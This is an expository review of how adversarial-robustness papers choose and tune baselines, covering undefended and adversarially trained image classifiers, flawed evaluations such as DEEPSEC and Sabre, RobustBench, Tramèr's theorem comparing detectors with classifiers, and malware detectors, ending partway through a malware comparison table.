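If an adversarially trained model has a clean accuracy of 84%, a reader can't tell whether the training lowered accuracy by two percentage points or ten. Bunzel gives this example to explain why robustness papers should include an undefended model, which he calls a vanilla baseline.

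In July 2026, *VanillaBench* compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with such baselines. The models date from 2018 to 2024 and come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust models with AutoAttack. They cover CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet tracks and one of the two CIFAR-10 tracks limit how much each pixel can change. The other CIFAR-10 track limits the Euclidean length, or $\ell_2$ norm, of the whole change.

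For a robust model $m$ with clean accuracy $a_m$ and a reference accuracy $r$, the gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}(m,r)=a_m-r$$

A negative gap means that the robust model is less accurate on unattacked images. Bunzel uses several kinds of reference:

- **Best:** the highest accuracy in the results listed on Papers with Code, a website that collects published results.
- **Median:** the middle result on the same list. Bunzel also gives the median of the ten best results, and calculates all of these with and without models that used extra training data.
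- **Year-matched:** the best result published by the end of the year in which the robust model appeared.
- **Architecture-matched:** the published accuracy of the same network with ordinary training, or of a related network if there is no figure for the same one.

The average gaps, in percentage points, use references that include models with extra data:

| Track | Robust models | Best | Median | Year-matched | Architecture-matched | Exact architecture only |
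|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −11.9 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −29.4 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −17.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The gap to the best model is the accuracy a user gives up by choosing a typical robust model over the most accurate one available. Much of that gap can come from differences in architecture and training data. The year-matched gap is nearly the same, because the best undefended results appeared early and no later result on the lists has beaten them.

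The exact-architecture column gives the closest estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. Its figure for the first CIFAR-10 track, 7.9 points, happens to match the loss in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 experiment. But two models were about 0.4 points more accurate than their architecture-matched references.

These comparisons are still imperfect. The published accuracies come from different training procedures, and about a quarter of the robust models on the first track used extra data, which may hide some of the loss in accuracy. Only 90 of the 186 models have an exact match, while 94 have a related network as a substitute and two have neither.

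One substitution on CIFAR-100 appears to be wrong. Bunzel puts the most robust model's clean accuracy of 75.13% at 20.21 points below its reference, which implies a reference of 95.34%. That is exactly the figure he gives for the substitute network on CIFAR-10, and it is almost as high as the best CIFAR-100 result from any model (96.08%). The average of −17.5 therefore probably overstates the loss, and the −14.0 from the ten exact matches is safer.

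Bunzel doesn't think researchers leave out undefended models to hide the drawbacks of their defenses. They write for other robustness researchers, who compare new robust models with earlier ones. They also often use architectures that are uncommon on ordinary leaderboards, so there is no obvious undefended model to compare with. When a robust model is trained on extra data, it is also unclear whether the undefended model should have that data too.

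Ghamizi and colleagues found the opposite omission in software engineering, where papers improved undefended models and never tried adversarial training. Both omissions leave out a model that readers need. Including an undefended model takes little extra compute for anyone who has already done adversarial training, and using the same architecture and data would avoid most of the problems with Bunzel's references. However, an undefended model shows only what is lost by adding a defence. Showing that a new defence is more robust than existing ones still requires comparing it with other robust models.

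### Claims that an undefended baseline can support

A comparison with an undefended baseline can show that a detector, as currently used, fails under a particular attack. It can also show that one finished system resists that attack better than another, which may be all a buyer needs to know. A claim about lost clean accuracy requires an undefended model, which should have the same architecture and training data as the robust one.

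If only the new method had adversarial training, comparing it with an unmodified baseline can't show what caused a gain in robustness. Authors who can't adversarially train the baseline, or find it too expensive, should therefore claim only that their complete system performed better.

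## Whether the adversarially trained baseline is strong enough

A paper can include an adversarially trained baseline and still exaggerate its own gain if the baseline was trained badly or the attack on the new defence was too weak. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026, a network with ordinary training had 0% accuracy under attack, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 44.0%, and a network that other researchers trained in much the same way in 2020 had 53.4%.

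A new defence that keeps 54% accuracy under attack would beat the ordinary network by 54 points, the older adversarially trained one by 10, and the newer one by less than 1. So even a poor adversarially trained baseline removes most of the false gain. But researchers trying to improve on adversarial training usually compete over a few points, and a poor baseline can easily add that much to the apparent gain.

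### Stopping at the right time

Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that adversarial training makes a network less robust if it continues for too long. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy throughout. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, dropped after 100 and 150 epochs. Shortly after the first drop, the network had 56.8% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. After that, its loss on attacked training images kept falling, but its accuracy on attacked test images declined to 48.6% by the end of training.

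Ordinary training rarely has this problem, so researchers were used to training for as long as they could. Doing the same with an adversarially trained baseline made it about eight points worse. Rice and colleagues found a loss of 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet.

The TRADES paper reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which researchers saw as a substantial improvement on PGD training. With early stopping, plain PGD training did slightly better. Rice and colleagues took its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network), used the same architecture and 20-step attack as the TRADES paper, and got 57.7%. TRADES also depended on early stopping, and its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when they ran it to the end.

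"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" concludes that early stopping can match virtually all the recent gains over PGD training. The methods it names are TRADES, feature denoising (which adds filters inside the network), logit pairing (which rewards similar outputs for an image and its attacked copy), and ME-Net. The comparison with TRADES is the most informative because both sides used the same architecture and attack.

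Both 57.7% and the TRADES figure are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each checkpoint by its score on the test set. The effect seems small. When Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to choose the checkpoint for a smaller network, they got 53.1%, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

One method still beat the stronger baseline: Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier and stopped early, and the smaller network reached 59.8%. Penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images did not significantly improve on early stopping.

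### Settings that change the ranking

Even without early stopping, Rice and colleagues got much better PGD results than Mądry and colleagues. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) looked for the reason in the training settings of dozens of papers.

Training settings varied widely across the 21 methods that Pang and colleagues list as tested on CIFAR-10. The runs lasted 30 to 300 epochs, with batches of 32 to 256 images. Only two methods stopped training early. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights a little at each update to limit overfitting, was 0.0001 in four methods, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight.

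Pang and colleagues then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD, varied the settings one at a time, and kept the checkpoint that did best under a ten-step attack. The budget was 8/255 per pixel, with no extra training data. For a network called WideResNet-34-10 (the numbers give its depth and width), weight decay had these effects:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
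| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

The lowest weight decay lowers accuracy by more than 7 points under PGD and nearly 6 under AutoAttack. The change in weight decay is fivefold, though Pang and colleagues call it slight, and all three values were in common use. Clean accuracy hardly changes, so someone who tunes a baseline on unattacked images would not notice the problem.

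Some other settings mattered almost as much. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered accuracy under PGD from 56.6% to 50.2%, though a matching increase in the learning rate reversed most of the drop. On a smaller network, replacing the usual optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) with Adam lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 44.0%. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training made little difference.

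The next table puts two sets of their results side by side. It gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the same WideResNet-34-10:

| Training method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| TRADES | 50.9% | 53.8% |

With equal weight decay, TRADES is ahead by 2.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the value used. A paper that gave TRADES the better value and its PGD baseline the worse one could report a gain of 5.1 points. With the values swapped, PGD would be ahead by 1.3 points.

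Rice and colleagues trained their PGD networks with a weight decay of 0.0005, while the TRADES code used 0.0002 and already stopped early. PGD training probably matched TRADES partly because of its higher weight decay, and TRADES keeps a small lead when the settings are the same. The mismatch put TRADES, the newer method, at a disadvantage, which shows that unequal tuning can hide a real improvement as well as create a false one.

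For CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues recommend a baseline with batches of 128, the usual optimiser, a weight decay of 0.0005 and early stopping. They also recommend that the network rescale its internal signals using stored averages, rather than those of the current batch, while the inner attack runs. Mild label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence, may help a little. When they retrained TRADES, then two years old, on a wider network, increasing the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.6% to 54.4%. They report this as a new state of the art.

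Adversarial training settings that work well on one dataset may not suit others. A malware researcher who copies a published recipe could still end up with a weak baseline, and would do better to tune the settings on validation examples that have been attacked.

### The DEEPSEC dispute

Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. They re-implemented many published methods and tested them in one framework. On CIFAR-10, a simple form of adversarial training that they called NAT had the highest average security, ahead of the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues.

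Carlini, in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, a poster at the same conference, argued that this ranking was wrong. Earlier attacks aimed directly at the two defences had found NAT less accurate on every measure of distortion. He also found that DEEPSEC's version of PGD training differed from the original in three ways:

- It mixed unattacked images into the training, although the method trains only on attacked ones.
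- It used a small network, although the method needs a large one.
- It trained for 20 epochs instead of 83. (The 83 epochs refer to the network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as an earlier draft by Carlini specifies.)

Carlini says only that these differences may have caused the wrong ranking. He did not retrain the network, and other faults in DEEPSEC's tests could also have contributed. Ling and colleagues altered images to fool an undefended network and then showed the same images to every defended one, so they never aimed an attack at a defence. At least one of their attacks was also much too weak. Their FGSM made an ordinary network misclassify 30.4% of digits, while Carlini's version made the same network misclassify 66%.

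They also scored each defence by its average accuracy over many attacks. A defence that keeps 90% accuracy against two attacks and 10% against a third averages about 63%. A defence that keeps 60% against all three has a lower average but is far harder to break, since an attacker can choose the attack that works best.

DEEPSEC shows that comparing every method in one framework with the same tests can still mislead if one of the methods is poorly reimplemented. Carlini points out that correct open-source versions of the attacks and of PGD training already existed, which Ling and colleagues could have used to check their own.

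### An impossible result

In 2024 the same conference accepted Sabre, a defence that filters each input before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. The paper included adversarial training as a baseline and claimed that Sabre had over 60% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Carlini (2024) explains why no defence can do this in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*.

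Every pixel value $x_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so

$$|x_i-0.5|\le 0.5$$

The attacker can therefore set every pixel to 0.5, which turns any image into the same solid grey. A classifier can't tell which of the ten digits the original image showed, so it is right about one time in ten. An accuracy above roughly 10% at this budget means that the attack used in the evaluation was weaker than this simple one.

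*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) reprints the Sabre team's reply to this and other criticisms. The team accepts the theory but says it doesn't guarantee that an attack will find such images. That is true of an attack that has to search, but the grey image requires no search. Robust accuracy concerns the worst input within the budget, so the 60% was evidence about the team's attack rather than about Sabre.

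The cause was a fault in the evaluation code, which gave the attack misleading gradients. With the fault corrected, Carlini reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and on MNIST at the usual budget of 0.3. The authors then released three revised versions of the code. Carlini reduced the accuracy of each to 4% or less on CIFAR-10, although for one he had to train the model himself.

One revision of Sabre rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white. Carlini's attack succeeded against it 21% of the time. An earlier study had reported a 13% attack success rate against rounding alone, so the simplest baseline did better than the full system.

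The adversarially trained baseline in the Sabre paper was also much too weak. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the paper reports that attacks succeeded against it more than 70% of the time, but Carlini says the correct figure is about 11%. The Sabre team replies that it used a public implementation and trained against a 7-step attack, while the better-known result comes from training against 40 steps. Even if that explains the whole difference, Sabre was compared with a much weaker model than readers would expect. A defense could appear to lower the attack success rate by as much as 70 points against this baseline, compared with at most 11 against the established one.

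A reviewer could have found both problems without running any code, because the grey-image argument and results for adversarial training on MNIST at that budget had already been published.

### What RobustBench standardises

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) describes a public leaderboard designed to avoid several of DEEPSEC's mistakes. All models on a track are tested with the same budget, which matches the one they were trained for. The main test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence. Each attack gets only the images on which the earlier ones failed, so an image counts as correct only if the model withstands all four. AutoAttack needs no tuning for individual models, and the organisers run it themselves instead of relying on figures from the models' developers.

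RobustBench excludes three kinds of model: those whose gradients are mostly zero, those that make random choices, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Standard attacks often fail against such models even when the models are no more robust. ME-Net would be excluded because it discards pixels at random. These exclusions make the scores more reliable, but they leave out many of the defences whose claims most need checking.

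AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One sign of this is that a gradient-free attack does better than the gradient-based ones, as happened with a model that kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. When Croce and colleagues repeated the gradient-free attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. The leaderboard therefore has a second column for the lowest accuracy obtained with any attack, and ranks models by it.

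The second column changed the verdict on MeanSparse, a method from 2024 that suppresses small variations in the internal features of an already trained network. Its inventors added it to some of the most robust networks available, so nobody could call the baselines weak. RobustBench gives these results for CIFAR-10, and RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for CIFAR-100:

| Adversarially trained network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
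|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appears to add between 1.0 and 2.1 points. Under the adapted attack, which replaces the gradient of the added operation with a more useful approximation, each network does slightly worse with MeanSparse than without it. Bunzel, who uses only the AutoAttack figures, still names a MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

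Ranked by lowest known robust accuracy, the best CIFAR-10 model in April 2026 was the plain WideResNet-94-16, with 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can therefore still get it to misclassify more than a quarter of the images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked this model first in June. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy was 42.7%.

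That model is a strong competitor for any new defence, but it would be a poor baseline for testing whether a new idea works. Its training used 300 million synthetic images, and data has a large effect on robustness. Two WideResNet-70-16 networks from the same 2020 paper reach 57.1% robust accuracy without extra data and 65.9% with it. The leaderboard marks models that use extra data but doesn't count synthetic images as extra, so readers have to check the notes on each entry.

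RobustBench standardises how models are tested but not how they are trained. To show that a gain comes from a new idea, researchers still have to train the same network on the same data without that idea. Some reviewers also ask them to use the same amount of compute.

### Objections to the benchmark

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) object in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack's changes to images are unrealistically strong at the usual budget of 8/255. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network, then tried to identify the altered images with a simple detector that looks for unusual frequency patterns in the network's internal features. AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but the detector missed only 0.33% of the altered images. It missed 47% of those from DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that works, and 41% of those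 from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Lorenz and colleagues also object to the small size of CIFAR-10 images, which measure 32 by 32 pixels. When they moved to images of 64 and 128 pixels a side, the changes made by AutoAttack and similar attacks became easier to detect, but DeepFool's did not. They argue that a ranking on CIFAR-10 may therefore be a poor guide to practical systems, and that the benchmark could hold back defences that would be useful in practice.

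The point about image size is a good reason not to rely on CIFAR-10 alone. The detection results are weaker evidence, because the AutoAttack examples were not optimized to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to evade it, and might well use less than the full perturbation budget to do so. Croce and colleagues themselves describe resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

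Lorenz and colleagues also ran their tests on networks with ordinary training. Their results are relevant to whether the threat model is realistic, but they don't show that AutoAttack ranks adversarially trained models incorrectly.

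## A yardstick for detectors of adversarial examples

An adversarially trained classifier has to find the correct label for every altered image. A system with an adversarial-example detector can also reject images, which makes its task easier. If such a system scores 90% and a classifier scores 60% at the same perturbation budget, the difference may come from the easier task. Tramèr points out that detectors have no benchmark like RobustBench, and no baseline that has lasted as well as adversarial training. But he proves that the two can be compared fairly if the classifier faces half the detector's budget.

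Tramèr illustrates this with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 per pixel. Defence B can reject inputs and has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. Most researchers would doubt the claim for A, because the best classifier at the time reached about 79% at that budget without extra data. The claim for B is harder to judge, since rejecting an image seems easier than labelling it, but the budget is twice as large. Tramèr shows that the two claims are equivalent, apart from the computing time needed.

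### The theorem and the overlapping balls

Tramèr counts a system with a detector as robust on an input $x$ if it labels $x$ itself correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the budget. Without the requirement on $x$ itself, a system could score 100% by rejecting everything. The share of inputs on which the system isn't robust is its robust risk with detection:

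$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f_{\text{det}})=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,f_{\text{det}}(x)\ne y,\ \text{or some } \hat x \text{ with } d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon \text{ has } f_{\text{det}}(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\,\big]$$

Here $\hat x$ is an altered version of $x$, and $\bot$ means the system rejects the input. The ordinary risk $R(f)$ is the error rate on unaltered inputs, with rejections counted as errors. For a classifier that can't reject, the robust risk $R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of inputs with at least one misclassified version within $\epsilon$.

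The theorem holds for any distance $d$ that is a metric. Suppose that $R(f_{\text{det}})=\alpha$ and $R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f_{\text{det}})=\beta$. Then one can construct a classifier $f_{\text{clf}}$ with

$$R(f_{\text{clf}})\le\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad R^{\epsilon/2}_{\text{adv}}(f_{\text{clf}})\le\beta$$

The classifier handles an input $\hat x$, which may or may not be altered, as follows:

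1. Run the detector system on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the system does not reject, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

To see why this works, draw a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around an original image $x$ on which the detector system is robust. The system labels $x$ correctly, and nothing in the ball gets a wrong label. An attacker with half the budget moves the image to some $\hat x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ from $x$. Now draw a smaller ball of radius $\epsilon/2$ around $\hat x$, which is where the classifier searches. By the triangle inequality, any point $x'$ in the smaller ball satisfies

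$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

The smaller ball therefore lies inside the larger one, so it contains no wrong labels. It also contains $x$, which the system doesn't reject, so the search always has a point to find, and any point it finds has the correct label. So the classifier can fail only on inputs where the detector system also fails, which gives the bound $\beta$.

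Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

The search in step 2 is difficult. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and at 4/255 each can take up to nine values. Checking every combination would mean running the system up to $9^{3072}$ times, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Following gradients would be faster, but the detector is usually a neural network, so the search could get stuck before finding an image that the network accepts.

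The classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr's argument depends on this because robustness currently seems to be limited more by data than by computation. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but the trained models still make errors on new images. Nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by giving it unlimited time for each image. A detector that implies a record-breaking classifier should therefore surprise researchers about as much as the classifier itself would, even if the classifier is too slow to use.

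Tramèr also proves the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, one can build a detector system that is robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within $\epsilon/2$. This construction is also slow, and it can lower clean accuracy, because the system rejects every unaltered image on which the classifier isn't robust.

### From a detection rate to an implied classifier

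Papers on detectors usually report a false-positive rate (FPR) on unaltered inputs and a false-negative rate (FNR), the share of attacked inputs that the detector misses. Tramèr adds these to the classifier's ordinary error rate:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f_{\text{det}})\le \text{FPR}+\text{FNR}+R(f_{\text{det}})$$

In this formula, $R(f_{\text{det}})$ counts only wrong labels on unaltered inputs, since the false-positive rate already counts rejections. The sum counts some inputs twice, so the paper's actual claim may be stronger than the result suggests.

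Raghuram and colleagues' 2021 detector is a useful example because they tested it with adaptive attacks. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the classifier mislabelled 5% and the detector wrongly flagged at most 20%. The detector missed at most 19% of attacks with a Euclidean ($\ell_2$) budget of 4.0. That implies a robust accuracy of at least $100-5-20-19=56\%$. By the theorem, a slow classifier therefore exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.0. The best adversarially trained classifier that Tramèr knew of had 10%.

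The same detector's results on MNIST imply a robust accuracy of at least 74% at a budget of 8.9. This budget is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could usually turn one into the other. As with Sabre's 60%, the result is better explained by a weak attack than by a strong defence.

Tramèr converted the claims of 14 detectors in this way, and 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than the best available, though none of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. For example, a 2019 paper claimed 75% robust accuracy for its CIFAR-10 detector at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.9, while the best classifier had 30% at half that budget. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and later work broke several of the detectors.

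The comparison looks very different for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. Each pair is within two points, which suggests that a factor of two is about right for current methods. But Tramèr considers the theorem less informative here, because unlimited computation clearly helps with certification by making it possible to check every point in the ball.

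The theorem doesn't prove any of the 12 claims false, since each detector might imply a much better classifier. Passing the test doesn't prove a claim true either. The standard also rises as classifiers improve, so a claim that seemed implausible in 2021 may seem plausible later.

The theorem doesn't cover some threat models. Adversarial patches, which are regions that the attacker can repaint freely, are excluded because patch size doesn't obey the triangle inequality. The proof also doesn't cover malware attacks that may add features but never remove them, because the classifier's search has to undo the attacker's additions and could remove original features too. A paper that reports only AUROC can't be checked either, because the formula needs error rates at a particular threshold.

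### Adversarially training the detector itself

Another way to get a baseline is to adversarially train a detector. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) does this with RADAR, which leaves the image classifier unchanged and trains a separate network to tell attacked images from unaltered ones.

The experiments tested 18 detectors, one for each combination of six network architectures and three datasets. The datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 50 classes from ImageNet. Each detector protected a classifier with the same architecture, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16/255.

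The detectors first learned to recognise images from an ordinary PGD attack on the classifier. Lapid and colleagues then trained them for another 20 epochs on equal numbers of unaltered images and images from orthogonal PGD (OPGD), an adaptive attack designed to fool the classifier and the detector together. Each OPGD step towards one of these goals leaves out the part that lies along the gradient for the other, so that the two interfere less. The tests also used selective PGD (SPGD), which works only on goals not yet reached.

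The attack success rates below are averages over the six architectures, with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate:

| Dataset | Before RADAR, OPGD | Before RADAR, SPGD | After RADAR, OPGD | After RADAR, SPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 85% | 1% | 2% |
| SVHN | 98% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 98% | 99% | 0% | 0% |

Before RADAR training, every detector had an AUROC of 1.00 against ordinary PGD, but most had 0.00 against the adaptive attacks. A new detector could therefore beat these networks easily if it alone had trained on adaptive attacks. The same problem affects the comparison between RADAR and four earlier detectors. At 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, RADAR has 99.8% robust accuracy under OPGD, compared with 89.8% for ContraNet and zero for the other three. Lapid and colleagues don't report how any of the four would perform with RADAR's training.

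The before-and-after results are better evidence that the training caused the improvement, but they still depend on the attacks used. Tramèr's formula gives a reason to doubt them. With a ResNet-50 as both classifier and detector on CIFAR-10, the classifier has 93.4% clean accuracy, and the reported attack success rate rounds to zero. Allowing for 5% false positives, the pair would have a robust accuracy of about 88% at 16/255. By the formula, this implies a slow classifier with about 88% robust accuracy at 8/255, where the best model on RobustBench in April 2026 had 73.7%.

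In RADAR's results, attacks generally succeeded less often as the budget grew, and the success rate reached 17% for some detectors at other budgets. An attacker who may change pixels by up to 16/255 can always choose a smaller change, so the true success rate can't fall when the budget rises. The attacks at the larger budgets must have missed altered images that would have worked, possibly because the step size of 0.03, nearly half the 16/255 budget, was too coarse.

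After RADAR, the attacker's loss also stopped improving within a few steps. Lapid and colleagues see this as a sign of robustness, but an attack can also stall because the gradients have become misleading. OPGD and SPGD both follow gradients, so a strong gradient-free attack on both the classifier and the detector would help settle the question.

Lapid and colleagues write that there is no trade-off with clean accuracy because they never modify the classifier. This is true of the classifier alone, but at a 5% false-positive rate the whole system rejects one in twenty unaltered images. A comparison with an adversarially trained classifier should count those rejections as errors.

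### Adding a detector to a robust classifier

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector that combines the two approaches. It is based on the idea that attacks cause unusually large changes at a few of a network's layers. One part of the detector reconstructs the outputs of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer and measures the error. The other part transforms the image slightly and compares the change in the prediction with the change inside the network. Fitting the detector requires only unattacked images. A revised version of the paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, includes more tests with adaptive attacks.

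With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and a 5% false-positive rate, the system accepts and correctly labels 88.7% of unaltered images. Under a PGD attack on the classifier alone, at 8/255, it rejects or correctly labels 99.3% of images. The two error rates, 11.3% and 0.7%, add up to 12%, so the implied robust accuracy is at least 88%. By the theorem, this implies a slow classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 4/255. Tramèr's figure for the best classifier at that budget was 79%, so a reader in 2021 had good reason to expect that a better attack would break the system.

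Yun and colleagues ran an attack that optimised jointly for fooling the classifier and lowering the detector's score. It cut robust accuracy to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on the weight given to each goal. These figures cover only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

With an adversarially trained classifier, the new detector scored 93.3% to 93.6% against the same kind of attack. A large part of the improvement must come from the classifier. With an ordinary classifier, an earlier detector called BEYOND scored 19.5% at a 25% false-positive rate, at least 25 points behind the new one. With adversarially trained classifiers, BEYOND's reported score is 93.2%, and the new detector leads by only about one or two points.

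To isolate what the detector adds, one needs the robust accuracy of the same classifier without it. Yun and colleagues provide this for three adversarially trained classifiers under an adaptive attack. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the share of the classifier's errors that the detector flagged:

| Classifier alone | Classifier with detector | Gain in points | Errors flagged |
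|---|---|---|---|
| 6.84% | 77.44% | 70.60 | 76% |
| 12.71% | 74.57% | 61.86 | 71% |
| 55.88% | 83.08% | 27.20 | 62% |

The detector gets credit here for 27.20 points of the 83.08%, since the classifier already had the other 55.88%. An equation in the paper makes this explicit. Let $K$ be the event that the classifier labels an attacked image correctly, $K^c$ the event that it doesn't, and $Q$ the event that the detector flags the image. Then

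$$RA_{\text{sys}}=\Pr(K\cup Q)=RA_{\text{cls}}+\Pr(Q\cap K^c)$$

where $RA_{\text{sys}}$ and $RA_{\text{cls}}$ are the robust accuracy of the system and of the classifier. Adding a detector can never lower robust accuracy by this measure, so a high total is no evidence that the detector works. Only the last term measures its contribution.

Even a detector that flags images at random can make that term positive. Flagging 5% of all images this way would add 2.2 points to the most robust classifier in the table, and flagging half would add 22. Yun and colleagues don't give the false-positive rate or clean accuracy for these three systems, so it's hard to tell how much better than chance the 27.20 points are. The false-positive rate may well have been high. With an ordinary classifier, their system needed a 50% false-positive rate to reach 68.5% to 74.8% under the adaptive attack described above,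 and at that rate it correctly labelled and accepted fewer than half of all unaltered images.

The results also show that the detector is less useful when the classifier is stronger. For the most robust classifier, it flagged 73% of all attacked images, including 82% of those the classifier labelled correctly anyway but only 62% of those it got wrong. If the detector had flagged images independently of whether the classifier was right, the combined accuracy would have been 88.1%.

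The 83.08% is consistent with what was known about classifiers. If the attack used the 8/255 budget of the other adaptive tests, the figure should be compared with Tramèr's 79% at 4/255. The 83.08% is only an upper limit on robust accuracy with detection, because it doesn't account for unaltered images that the system rejects or mislabels. With a hypothetical false-positive rate of 5% and clean error rate of 15%, robust accuracy with detection would be at least 63%.

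The reverse theorem also gives a way to judge the gain of 27.20 points. It turns a classifier into a slow detector system whose robust accuracy at 8/255 is at least the classifier's own at 4/255, so the difference between the classifier's accuracy at 4/255 and at 8/255 is a natural standard for what a detector might add. Tramèr's reference classifier has 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255, so halving the budget from 8/255 can raise its accuracy by at most 20 points. A gain of 27.20 points is somewhat larger, but it doesn't yet account for false positives. Measuring the accuracy of Yun and colleagues' own classifier at 4/255 would be a more direct check.

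## Comparisons in malware, intrusion and AI-text detection

Security papers often use a single table to rank detectors that were trained in different ways. Before crediting the top detector's design for its rank, a reader has to check which detectors were adversarially trained and consider whether the ranking would hold if all of them had been.

### Android malware with and without hardening

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi compared eight Android malware models that use the same 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests. DNN is an undefended neural network. KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN each add an adversarial-example detector to a similar network, without adversarial training. AT-rFGSM is adversarially trained against the attack that Al-Dujaili and colleagues developed, and AT-MaxMA against a mixture of attacks, but neither has a detector. PAD-SMA combines both defences by training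 a malware classifier and an ICNN detector against another mixture of attacks.

The attacker knows each model in full and also has to evade any adversarial-example detector. The table gives the attack success rate by the number of features the attacker may change. The last column gives the false-positive rate on unaltered apps, counting every app that either component flags:

| Model | Adversarial training | Adversarial-example detector | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | False positives |
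|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN | no | no | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 3.13% |
| KDE | no | yes | 93.07% | 100% | 100% | 5.53% |
| DLA | no | yes | 91.20% | 100% | 100% | 4.28% |
| DNN+ | no | yes | 97.45% | 100% | 100% | 6.22% |
| ICNN | no | yes | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 10.63% |
| AT-rFGSM | yes | no | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 6.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | yes | no | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 9.61% |
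| PAD-SMA | yes | yes | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 10.43% |

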